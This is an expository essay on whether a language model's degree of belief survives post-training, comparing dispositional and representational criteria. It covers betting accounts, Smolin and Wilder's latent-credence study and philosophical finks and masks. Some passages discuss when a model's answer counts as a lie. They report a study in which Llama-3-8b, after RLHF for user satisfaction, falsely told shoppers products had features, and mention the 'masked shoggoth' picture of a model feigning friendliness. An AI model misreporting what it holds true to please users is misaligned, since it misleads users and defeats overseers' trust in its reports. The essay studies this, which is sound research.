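# Does an AI's credence survive post-training? Dispositional and representational criteria

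## What it means to ask whether a credence survives post-training

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers and economists developed the notion for people, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict text, and in doing so acquires what looks like confidence in many propositions. Further training, called post-training, then changes how it answers, sometimes so much that it goes from mostly answering "yes" to a question to mostly answering "no". The earlier confidence may be gone, or it may still be in the network without showing in the answers. Which is true depends partly on the network and partly on what a credence is.

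### Credences and next-token probabilities

People hold their beliefs with different strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes a woman, Jessie, who holds three beliefs. She is almost certain that the food in her mouth is a tomato. She takes for granted that her son is at school but knows she could be wrong. Her belief that Stalin started out as a spy for the Tsar inside the Bolshevik party is conjecture. One common way to put numbers on such differences uses bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. That person's credence that the restaurant is open is 0.75.

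Language models work with another kind of probability. A model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use the question of who directed *Fight Club* as an example. One draw may yield "David", and once "David" is in the string, the next may yield "Fincher".

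A next-token probability lies between 0 and 1, as a credence does, but it attaches to a token rather than a proposition. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a next-token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how frequently the token follows in text, so a falsehood that people often repeat can be a very probable continuation. The two are closer when a single token makes up the whole answer. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, so that about 80% of the answers to which they give a probability of 80% are right. This is less surprising given that, in quiz text, the token that follows a question is usually the right answer.

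*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the standard terms for the stages of training. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the network predicts books, articles, computer code and forum discussions well. The result is a base model. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that earn high ratings. Post-training changes the model's answers by changing its weights. There is no separate store of opinions that it could edit or leave alone. Many practitioners nevertheless see it as drawing out what the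 base model already contains. The publisher Manning describes one textbook on RLHF as taking this "elicitation" view.

An activation is one of the intermediate numbers a neural network computes when it turns an input into an output. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations those statements produce.

### One question before and after post-training

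Suppose someone asks a base model whether a proposition p is true, then asks the same model again after post-training. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 (declining to answer) |
| Share of "yes" among yes-or-no answers | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose measuring a model's credence by a share of this sort, leaving out answers that neither affirm nor deny. Both 0.70 and 0.05 are expressed credences, numbers that an observer derives from a model's answers, bets or choices. Calling them expressed credences leaves open whether the model has an underlying credence.

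Very different kinds of feedback could produce this fall. In the standard formula for RLHF, which Aboulalaâ sets out, the ideal result multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Here r is the reward for the answer, and β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the earlier model. In the example, the odds on "yes" go from 7:3 in favour to 19:1 against, which requires the reward for "no" to exceed the reward for "yes" by about 3.8β. The table would be the same whether this difference in reward came from raters who know that p is false, raters who find p unwelcome, or a company that would rather its product denied p.

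When a model's stated credence in p falls from 0.70 to 0.05 after post-training, at least three descriptions fit the change. One is that post-training replaced the model's actual credence with the lower one, much as a person's confidence drops after reading a good refutation. Unlike a refutation, though, post-training need not supply any evidence about p. Hofweber and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can change what a model believes, but they class the change as an external modification, which happens without any reasoning by the model.

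The credence may also remain but go unexpressed. The network would then contain a retained state, an internal state that carried the model's confidence before post-training and still carries the same information. Post-training would have changed only how that state affects the model's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable human case, a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. AI researchers have a more lurid picture, discussed by Marks and colleagues, of a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that pretends to be a friendly assistant for reasons of its own. But an unexpressed credence requires only a retained state, which need not have any aims attached to it.

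Finally, the base model may never have had a credence in p. In that case, its 0.70 was only an estimate about text, and there was no credence for post-training to replace or hide. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs, while models fine-tuned for truthfulness may well have them. If they are right, the 0.05 could be the model's first credence in p.

### Two criteria for persistence

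To tell whether post-training replaces a credence or conceals it, we need a criterion for when a credence persists. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders philosophical accounts of belief by how much they require of a believer's internal structure. Dispositionalism is at the less demanding end and representationalism at the more demanding end, and each suggests a criterion.

The dispositional criterion treats a credence as a pattern of dispositions to act, infer and report, so the credence persists as long as the pattern does. For dispositionalists, someone who believes p tends to assent to it when sincere, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it in making plans. The machinery inside matters only so far as it supports this pattern. The example model's shift from mostly affirming p to mostly denying it doesn't establish that post-training changed the credence,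 though it is usually taken to. Answering a direct question is only one disposition among many, and the others may not have changed. A disposition can also be present without showing, just as a glass in thick packing is still fragile.

Under the representational criterion, a credence persists as long as an internal state with its content, strength and functional role persists. For the base model in the example, the content is p and the strength is 0.70. The functional role consists of the state's typical causes and the effects it typically has in combination with other states. Representationalists think of a belief as a representation that the mind stores and can use in reasoning and planning. Their usual verdict is that a credence can survive post-training, because training may change the model's answers without changing the representation. A finding by Du, Li and colleagues (2025) in *How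 Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* seems to support this. They compared base and post-trained models and found that the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones was highly similar in both. But the position of p along that direction may still have changed. And if the old state survives but no longer affects the model's inferences and choices, it has lost part of its functional role.

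The two criteria are also more alike than their names suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dispositionalism can be treated as a limiting case of functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is. The dispositionalist counts only the effects. So neither of the usual verdicts follows from its criterion alone, and each verdict has to be tested on cases, human and artificial, in which what a believer says does not match what goes on inside the believer.

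### Existence, persistence and measurement

Discussions of the subject easily run together three questions:

1. Does the model have credences at all?
2. If it had a certain credence before post-training, does that credence persist afterwards?
3. How could anyone tell?

Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. They were asking about credences in a mentalist sense, as real states that help to cause behaviour. Behaviourists require only that an agent's choices fit the pattern a certain credence would produce. Evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense has since become much stronger. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social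 science experiments. They asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probability estimates, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. They inferred a single number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. The predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation for highly capable models and much less for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, but they leave open whether belief consists in being predictable in this way.

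Passing that test would not show whether the original credence persists. The post-trained model in the example might pass because all 16 outputs reflect a single value of 0.05. That would show that the model now behaves consistently as though p were improbable, but not whether a state that carried the 0.70 remains in the network, unused.

Even if everyone agreed that models have credences, measuring them would be difficult. Researchers ask a model to report its confidence, count how often it repeats an answer, or read off its next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks credences, partly because the user can sharpen or flatten the distribution over tokens by changing a setting called temperature. If the figures in the table are for a temperature of 1 and each answer is a single token, then lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the base model's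 share for "yes" from 0.70 to 0.84, and raising it to 2 lowers the share to 0.60, though the weights stay the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, typically 1, which makes the choice less arbitrary but does not show that the resulting number is a credence. Looking inside the network does not avoid the problem, since a state can carry information without being a belief. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife.

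### Why honesty depends on the answer

On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On this definition, Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true. Philosophers dispute several parts of the definition, but the requirement that a liar disbelieve what he asserts is widely accepted, as Viebahn notes in *What does it take to tell a lie?*.

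Which description is right affects whether the post-trained model's answer of "no" is sincere. If post-training replaced the credence, the answer is sincere, though it may be mistaken. If the credence of 0.70 remains, the model is denying something it holds to be more likely than not. That meets the central condition for a lie, though an intention to deceive would still have to be shown. If the base model had no credence in p, there was no earlier credence for the answer to contradict.

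Tests of honesty have to take a position on this, usually through how they measure belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive, and counts a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts that answer. This works well for a model that tells the truth in neutral settings and lies in others. The model in the example would pass, because most of its neutral answers are "no" as well. If post-training has kept a credence from showing in any neutral answer, the benchmark will treat it as gone. Hofweber and colleagues' share has a similar limit. It measures "revealed belief", and they say it will not work for models that have learned to lie.

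*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) interprets a change in what models claim after RLHF as concealment rather than a change of belief. Liang and colleagues had models advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature. When Llama-3-8b had information showing that a product lacked the feature, it still claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. They estimated the model's beliefs from its first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and found that these beliefs had not shifted in line with its claims. They concluded that the model had become not so much confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it". This conclusion assumes that the multiple-choice answers express the model's belief and that its claims to shoppers depart from it. The model is disposed to produce both, so a dispositionalist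 would ask why one should count for more.

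## Credence as a disposition to bet, choose and report

On the dispositional criterion, a credence of 0.70 in p is a pattern of bets, decisions, inferences and answers. The idea began with bets, which also gave rise to most of its difficulties.

### Bets and preferences

Frank Ramsey gave the classic account in his 1926 paper *Truth and Probability*. He took the strength of a belief to be, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it. The old way to measure this was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but crude, because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and because a second hundred dollars is usually worth less to someone than the first.

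Ramsey's remedy was to work out values and credences together, from preferences alone. Take a proposition in which a woman has no stake, such as that a coin will land heads, and suppose she doesn't mind whether a prize depends on heads or on tails. Her credence in heads is then 0.5. Suppose also that she would as soon have $40 for certain as $100 on heads and nothing on tails. For her, $40 lies halfway in value between nothing and $100. If she is also indifferent between $40 and a ticket worth $100 if p is true and nothing otherwise, her credence in p is 0.5, although the money alone would suggest 0.4. In general, if someone is indifferent between an outcome of value B and a gamble with value A if p is true and C if p is false, then

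credence in p = (B − C) / (A − C).

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of numerical credences with a more formal one. He treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage later proved the best-known theorem of this kind, which Keeling and Street summarise. Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. Carrying an umbrella, for example, has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one credence function, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit, represents the person as maximising expected utility.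 One axiom is transitivity, by which someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Another is the sure-thing principle, by which the choice between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same outcome.

On the behaviourist reading, which is common in microeconomics, the credence function is just a compact description of an agent's preferences, while mentalists take credence to be a real state behind those preferences. Keeling and Street argue that machine-learning researchers generally mean credence in the mentalist sense. The researchers offer reported confidence and repeated answers as evidence, where a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. They also hope that a model's confidence will give some insight into its processing, which a mere description of its choices could not provide.

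For a behaviourist, a credence has changed if a different credence function now fits the choices. But choices reveal a credence only given an assumption about what the chooser wants. Suppose a model values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and post-training adds a penalty of 0.5 for saying "yes". If the model's credence in p is 0.70, "yes" has an expected value of 0.20 and "no" has 0.30, so it answers "no". A model with a credence of 0.05 and no such penalty gives the same answer. Wilder, a computer scientist who studies belief in language models, points out that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, and concludes that attributing beliefs requires a standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances.

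Another problem with bets is that offering one can change the belief it is meant to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, consider this a fundamental objection to the betting accounts of Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, they say that whether an agent accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have once someone offered it. For example, a woman may be almost certain that nobody will offer her a bet today, but nobody can measure that credence by offering her a bet on it. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because a bet reaches them as text, which enters the computation that produces the answer.

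Having a credence also does not seem to require having preferences. Someone who had stopped caring about anything could still think rain more likely than snow. A drastic response is to leave degree of belief undefined, as a primitive concept justified by its use in the theory of rational belief and decision. Dispositionalists can respond less drastically by treating betting as one disposition among many.

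### Belief as fitting a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* defends a broad version of this view. Superficialism holds that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the underlying brain or architecture. Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience and inference, as well as behaviour, as part of the surface. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revulsion at the sight of them and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal, since the believer may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. On this view, beliefs are like personality traits. An extravert's brain explains the extraversion, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever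 their brain was like.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is about why people care what others believe. Suppose Trina believes a pair of dungarees is hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different internal architecture, and so only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it for nearly everything they now use "believe" for. They would also apply it to new acquaintances, whose architecture they don't know.

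Because conscious experience is part of the pattern, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without it could be at most a borderline believer. For language models he therefore introduces "belief*", which doesn't require consciousness. A model believes* p if it consistently affirms p when asked directly, often brings up p where it is relevant, and rarely denies p or its obvious consequences. It must also combine p with its other beliefs* to reach further conclusions, and do all this fairly stably unless it meets new evidence against p. The stability condition is best applied to one set of weights at a time. Otherwise, if post-training reversed an answer without supplying evidence, the base model would never have had the belief*, just as a man who lost a belief through a head injury would never have held it.

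In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions, though they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. In 2026 experiments, Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models were much more coherent than weaker ones.

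A person can fit a stereotype partly, and Schwitzgebel counts this as a strength of the account. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, retell several of the "in-between" cases from his earlier papers. In one, a man who has not seen his university friend Konstantin for decades can no longer recall the name but could still pick it out of a list. In another, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work has closed. He complains to his wife and works out a new route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel holds that Ben fits the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed in some respects and not in others, and that there is nothing more to find out about whether he believes it.

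An in-between belief is different from a middling credence. Ben acts as if he is sure the bridge is closed when he is at his desk, and as if he is sure it is open when he is in the car. He did not set off thinking there was a one-in-ten chance that it was open. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would, among other things, look up the bridge before leaving and pack a book in case of delays.

Moore and Botterill reply that we can explain these cases better by looking at what underlies the dispositions. The man's memory of Konstantin's name is still stored but hard to reach, whereas Ben has a new belief that fails to override an old belief or a habit. Calling both cases "in-between" hides this difference. This is a fair point about explanation, but it settles what Ben believes only if beliefs are stored states, which Schwitzgebel denies.

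### Beliefs with no typical effects

Moore and Botterill's more damaging objection is what they call the argument from interactive function. What people do because of a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates believed it and drank. Dispositionalists like to use examples of beliefs that do have customary effects, such as the belief that it is raining, which leads people to take umbrellas. But the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. sends one person back to sleep and another running for a train, and the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any connection with most people's desires. The only typical disposition left in such cases is to state the belief if asked, provided one wants to be informative. Moore and Botterill call this the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism and find it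 lamentably thin.

Many of the questions researchers ask language models are about beliefs like the one about Napoleon. If holding such a belief is only a matter of giving certain quiz answers, then post-training that reverses the answer removes the belief, and a distorted report is no different from a changed credence. The usual verdict on the dispositional criterion would then be right.

Schwitzgebel's account suggests a reply to Moore and Botterill, though his article does not discuss them. He counts unusual behaviour as part of the pattern when the belief makes sense of it. Someone who wants to put off a suitor may wear plaid dungarees because they are hideous, and the disposition to do so is part of believing that they are. Similarly, Socrates's drinking fits his belief about the hemlock, given that he had accepted his sentence. Besides supplying a quiz answer, even the belief about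 Napoleon affects what someone would say about whether he ever returned to France from his last exile, where they would go to see his deathbed, and which bets they would take. Moore and Botterill's own example of an inert belief, that certain rocks contain lithium, begins to matter once industry needs batteries. A dispositionalist can say that the relevant dispositions were there from the start but had lacked an occasion to show.

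Such a list has no end, and its items are united by their connection with the content p. Moore and Botterill take this as a reason to identify the belief with stored information. They compare Schwitzgebel's approach to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means, with limping as an exception. This seems a good objection to the stereotype as a definition of belief, but a weaker objection to a criterion of persistence, which only has to compare a model's dispositions before and after post-training. For that comparison, an experimenter can hold the desires fixed by stating the stakes in the prompt.

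### A credence from "yes" and "no"

The quiz-game version does have the advantage of being easy to compute. Hofweber and colleagues define a language model's credence as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The term as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to assenting answers after the question "Is it the case that p?", including "yes", "sure" and longer phrases, and ds(p) is the total for dissenting answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only such answers, the ratio as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) is the share of "yes" in the running example, which is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70 before post-training and 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.57) = 0.05 after it.

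Hofweber and colleagues leave out refusals, irrelevant replies, and phrases like "I am quite sure that p". A model that says "I am quite sure" is commenting on its own state, and a good account should let us ask whether such comments match its credence. They also don't require credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model whose credences didn't would be irrational, but it could still have credences.

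Refusals make no difference to credence under this formula. If the post-trained model declined to answer 99% of the time and divided the other 1% in the same proportions as before, its credence would still be 0.05. The formula captures only "revealed belief" because it infers beliefs from assertions, and liars assert what they disbelieve. Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can make sense of a model's belief independently of the text it produces. A broader dispositional account doesn't need such an independent notion of belief, since it can compare the direct answer with the rest of the model's outputs.

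Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula, which they call the normalised bridge principle because it is meant to connect token probabilities with credences. They reject it, partly because of hedged answers. "Probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to p just as "yes" and "no" do, so there is no good reason to ignore them. But including them means combining the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Suppose that the 0.20 the base model gives to other answers consists entirely of hedges. The model's credence is then 0.76 if they all count as assent and 0.56 if they all count as dissent.

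A model can also give different probabilities to two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ...", and nothing makes one wording the right one. Settings outside the network also matter, mainly for methods that count repeated answers. In top-p sampling, for example, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, a threshold the user chooses. If "yes" is a single token with a probability of 0.56, setting p to 0.5 makes the base model say "yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest setting p to 1, which leaves the distribution intact.

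Temperature distorts in a more limited way. When each answer is one token, changing the temperature moves the share of "yes" answers towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it could not turn 0.70 into 0.05.

### One number behind sixteen outputs

The difficulties over wording arise from treating one answer as the credence itself. Smolin and Wilder instead treat every output as a noisy sign of a single hidden number, z. In their kidney-disease cases, the model was given a patient's age, body mass index, blood pressure history and similar details from a US health survey. In the Werewolf cases, it was given a game transcript from one player's point of view, and the question was whether another player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it was given the materials of a survey experiment, and the question was which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

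Of the 16 outputs for each case, one was a numerical probability, two were choices from five ordered options, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely", and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of the 13 was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were four decision problems, each in three versions. In one problem, the first version was an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, missing a case was described as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third was a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value would switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability in all three versions, 1/(r + 1), where r is the number of points the bet can gain. The four problems used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10%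 and 5%.

For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z),

where a = 1 means "yes" and logit(x) is the log odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The slope β, which must be positive, determines how sharply the decision depends on z. The constant α sets where the switch comes: the model is equally likely to choose either option when logit(z) = −α/β. The numerical report fixes the scale, since its average for a given z has to equal z. The restrictions matter, because with sufficiently flexible curves a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

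Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to fit and tune the equations and tested them on the rest. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

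Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions carried over to new settings. They fitted the equations to two of the three ways of posing the decisions and tested them on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, which also switched close to the thresholds stated in the prompts. Weaker models often needed a higher z to say "yes" when the decision was posed as a bet, which may parallel the human dislike of gambling that troubled Ramsey.

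This does much to answer the worry about rewording, since different prompts need not agree exactly if they all depend on the same number. For the best models, a single numerical report gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other outputs. Smolin and Wilder also found something like the interference that Eriksson and Rabinowicz describe. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A prompt may therefore partly measure a credence that the model has just formed, which raises the question of whether the network or the particular conversation holds it.

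The study has two limits that matter for post-training. It compared different models rather than one model before and after training, and its bets had no real stakes, since the prompt described points and the model replied in text. A sceptic could call all 16 outputs quiz answers, but they require the model to use its estimate in different ways, and a model trained only to deny p need not change all of them.

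### Distorted reports and changed credences

Smolin and Wilder's equation is easy to apply to the running example, although they did not use it to study post-training. If the direct answer is treated as one of the outputs, only "yes" and "no" answers are considered, and the base model has β = 1 and α = 0, then its probability of saying "yes" is z, or 0.70. The log odds of 0.70 are 0.85 and those of 0.05 are −2.94, so lowering α by about 3.79 reduces the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.05 without changing z. After that shift, the model would be more likely to say "yes" than "no" only to propositions for which z was above about 0.98.

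The standard formula for RLHF yields this kind of shift when raters favor "no" over "yes" by a fixed amount. The key question is whether the shift is confined to direct answers. The table gives the predicted probability of answering "yes" to the direct question and of accepting each of the four bets, using the same slope of 1 and the thresholds that the bets imply.

| Output | Base model | Only the direct answer shifts | Every output shifts |
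|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to p | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accepts a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Accepts a bet that gains 4 or loses 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Accepts a bet that gains 9 or loses 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Accepts a bet that gains 19 or loses 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If post-training shifts only the direct answer, the model denies p but still bets on it as before. If it also still relies on p in plans and infers what follows from p, nearly the whole pattern of a 0.70 credence is intact. The dispositional criterion then counts the credence as persisting despite the distorted report, just as a tactful friend can dislike your dungarees without saying so. In this case, the criterion contradicts the usual verdict that post-training changes the credence because it changes what the model says.

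In the last column, by contrast, lowering α by 3.79 in every output gives exactly the same probabilities as keeping α fixed and lowering z from 0.70 to 0.05. (If the slopes differ, each α has to fall by 3.79 times its own slope.) The simpler description is that the credence has fallen. No bet, choice or report could give more support to the alternative, that the model still holds p at 0.70 and training has distorted everything it does. If the numerical reports and inferences move as well, a dispositionalist will say that the credence is now 0.05, even if some trace of the old one remains in the network. The exception would be a case where something merely stops the old dispositions from showing, as packing stops fragile glass from breaking.

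A concordance score would not reveal such shifts, because moving every direct answer by the same amount leaves their order almost unchanged. Refitting the equations after post-training can also mislead, because the numerical report sets the scale of z. If post-training lowered only that report, from 0.70 to 0.05, refitting would put z at 0.05 and make the unchanged bets look as if they had shifted upwards. It is better to keep the equations fitted to the base model and use them to calculate the value of z that each kind of output implies after post-training. If the bets and decisions still imply 0.70 and the report implies 0.05, only the report has shifted.

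Some cases are in between because the outputs divide more evenly. Suppose the post-trained model denies p and advises users not to rely on it, but accepts the same bets as before and draws some of the old conclusions in its reasoning. Averaging these outputs into a credence of, say, 0.3 would misdescribe the model, just as calling Ben 50% confident about the bridge would misdescribe him. A dispositionalist can list which outputs fit 0.70 and which fit 0.05, and will deny that there is a further fact about which credence the model really has. No exact number of altered outputs separates an in-between case from a distorted report. Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether an attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand, and someone deciding whether to trust the model's advice may need a different answer from someone predicting its bets.

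The Llama model that recommended products to shoppers after RLHF for user satisfaction may be a case of this kind, since its multiple-choice answers did not shift in line with its claims. Two kinds of output are not enough for the dispositional criterion to favour concealment over an in-between belief. Having the model choose products itself, with a stated penalty for buying one that lacks the required feature, would help decide between the two.

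## How a disposition can be present without showing

If post-training shifts all of the example model's outputs to fit 0.05, a dispositionalist would normally conclude that the old credence of 0.70 is gone. That conclusion assumes that an object has a disposition only if it would display it when the occasion arose. Glass in thick packing is a counterexample, because it is still fragile but would not break if dropped. Philosophers have found several others.

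### Finks, masks and mimics

The assumption is half of the simple conditional analysis, on which x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x would do M if C obtained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis, and many others have relied on it without saying so. In the running example, C is someone asking whether p, and M is giving "yes" a share of 0.70. After post-training, the model would give "yes" a share of only 0.05, so on the simple analysis it has lost the old disposition.

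C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live before it does. The wire would conduct if touched, but until the device acts it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Before contact, that wire is live even though it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that adds or removes a disposition in the circumstances that would test it.

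The reverse-cycle case can seem suspect. If the device takes any time to act, some current flows first, so the wire does conduct. If it acts instantly, the case is so far-fetched that intuitions about it may be weak evidence. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) avoids the problem by choosing a slower effect. The wire is disposed to deliver enough current for long enough to electrocute someone, and an ordinary circuit breaker can interrupt that process partway.

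Packing leaves the glass as fragile as before but blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break. Mark Johnston (1992) called this kind of interference a mask, and Alexander Bird (1998) called it an antidote. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2008) illustrates the difference between a fink and a mask with a household fire that will burn the building down if it gets too hot. A heat detector that sets off a sprinkler is a fink, because the water puts the fire out. A detector that drops steel plates around the fireplace is a mask, because the fire keeps burning behind them.

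Mimics produce a disposition's effect without the disposition. An iron pot with a grenade attached would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A language model instructed to answer "yes" to everything would affirm p whatever its credence in p. If post-training conceals a credence, it has to both mask the old credence of 0.70 and mimic a credence of 0.05.

Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis replies to this kind of defence with a story about a sorcerer who wants to protect one fragile glass from a production line. He does nothing to it, but resolves to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anyone strikes it. If struck, the glass would not break. Yet it is exactly like the others from the line, which are plainly fragile, and Lewis holds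 that things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.

Not every disposition is intrinsic. McKitrick lists weight, visibility and vulnerability as dispositions that depend on a thing's surroundings, and according to the Stanford entry, such examples are hard to dismiss. But a language model's dispositions seem closer to fragility, which is intrinsic, than to vulnerability, since two copies of the same weights, run in the same way on the same text, give the same probabilities.

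### Lewis's analysis and the inside of the system

Lewis keeps the conditional but adds a causal basis. Somewhat simplified, his analysis is that x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x now has an intrinsic property K such that, if C occurred and x kept K for long enough, C and K would together cause x to do M. For the sorcerer's glass, K is its molecular structure. If someone struck the glass and the structure stayed the same, the glass would break, so it is fragile. The dead wire on the electro-fink has no such K yet, so it isn't live, even though it would conduct.

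K has to be intrinsic so that x isn't credited with a disposition that belongs to something else. Willie, for example, is a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible is the brother's. Lewis also requires C and K to be a complete cause as far as x's own properties go. Otherwise a glass with only half the structure needed for breaking would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

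Anyone who accepts this analysis has to examine the object's internal structure. The sorcerer's glass and a glass toughened at the factory would both survive a blow, and only their present structure distinguishes the fragile one. Similarly, whether a model that now denies p is still disposed to affirm it depends on whether its weights still contain a suitable K. This brings the dispositional criterion close to the representational one.

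The two criteria still differ over what K has to be. For Lewis, K can be any intrinsic property that helps cause the response, and it need not represent p. K can also change. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would lose one basis for fragility and at once gain another, and so would still break. Post-training might likewise replace the mechanism behind the 0.70 without changing any bet or answer. On Prior's view, having a disposition is having some suitable basis or other, so the disposition would survive the replacement. Armstrong identifies a disposition with its basis, so for him a new disposition would have replaced the old one. Lewis leaves this dispute open, but a dispositional criterion of persistence needs something like Prior's view. Otherwise a change in mechanism could end a credence without changing anything the model did.

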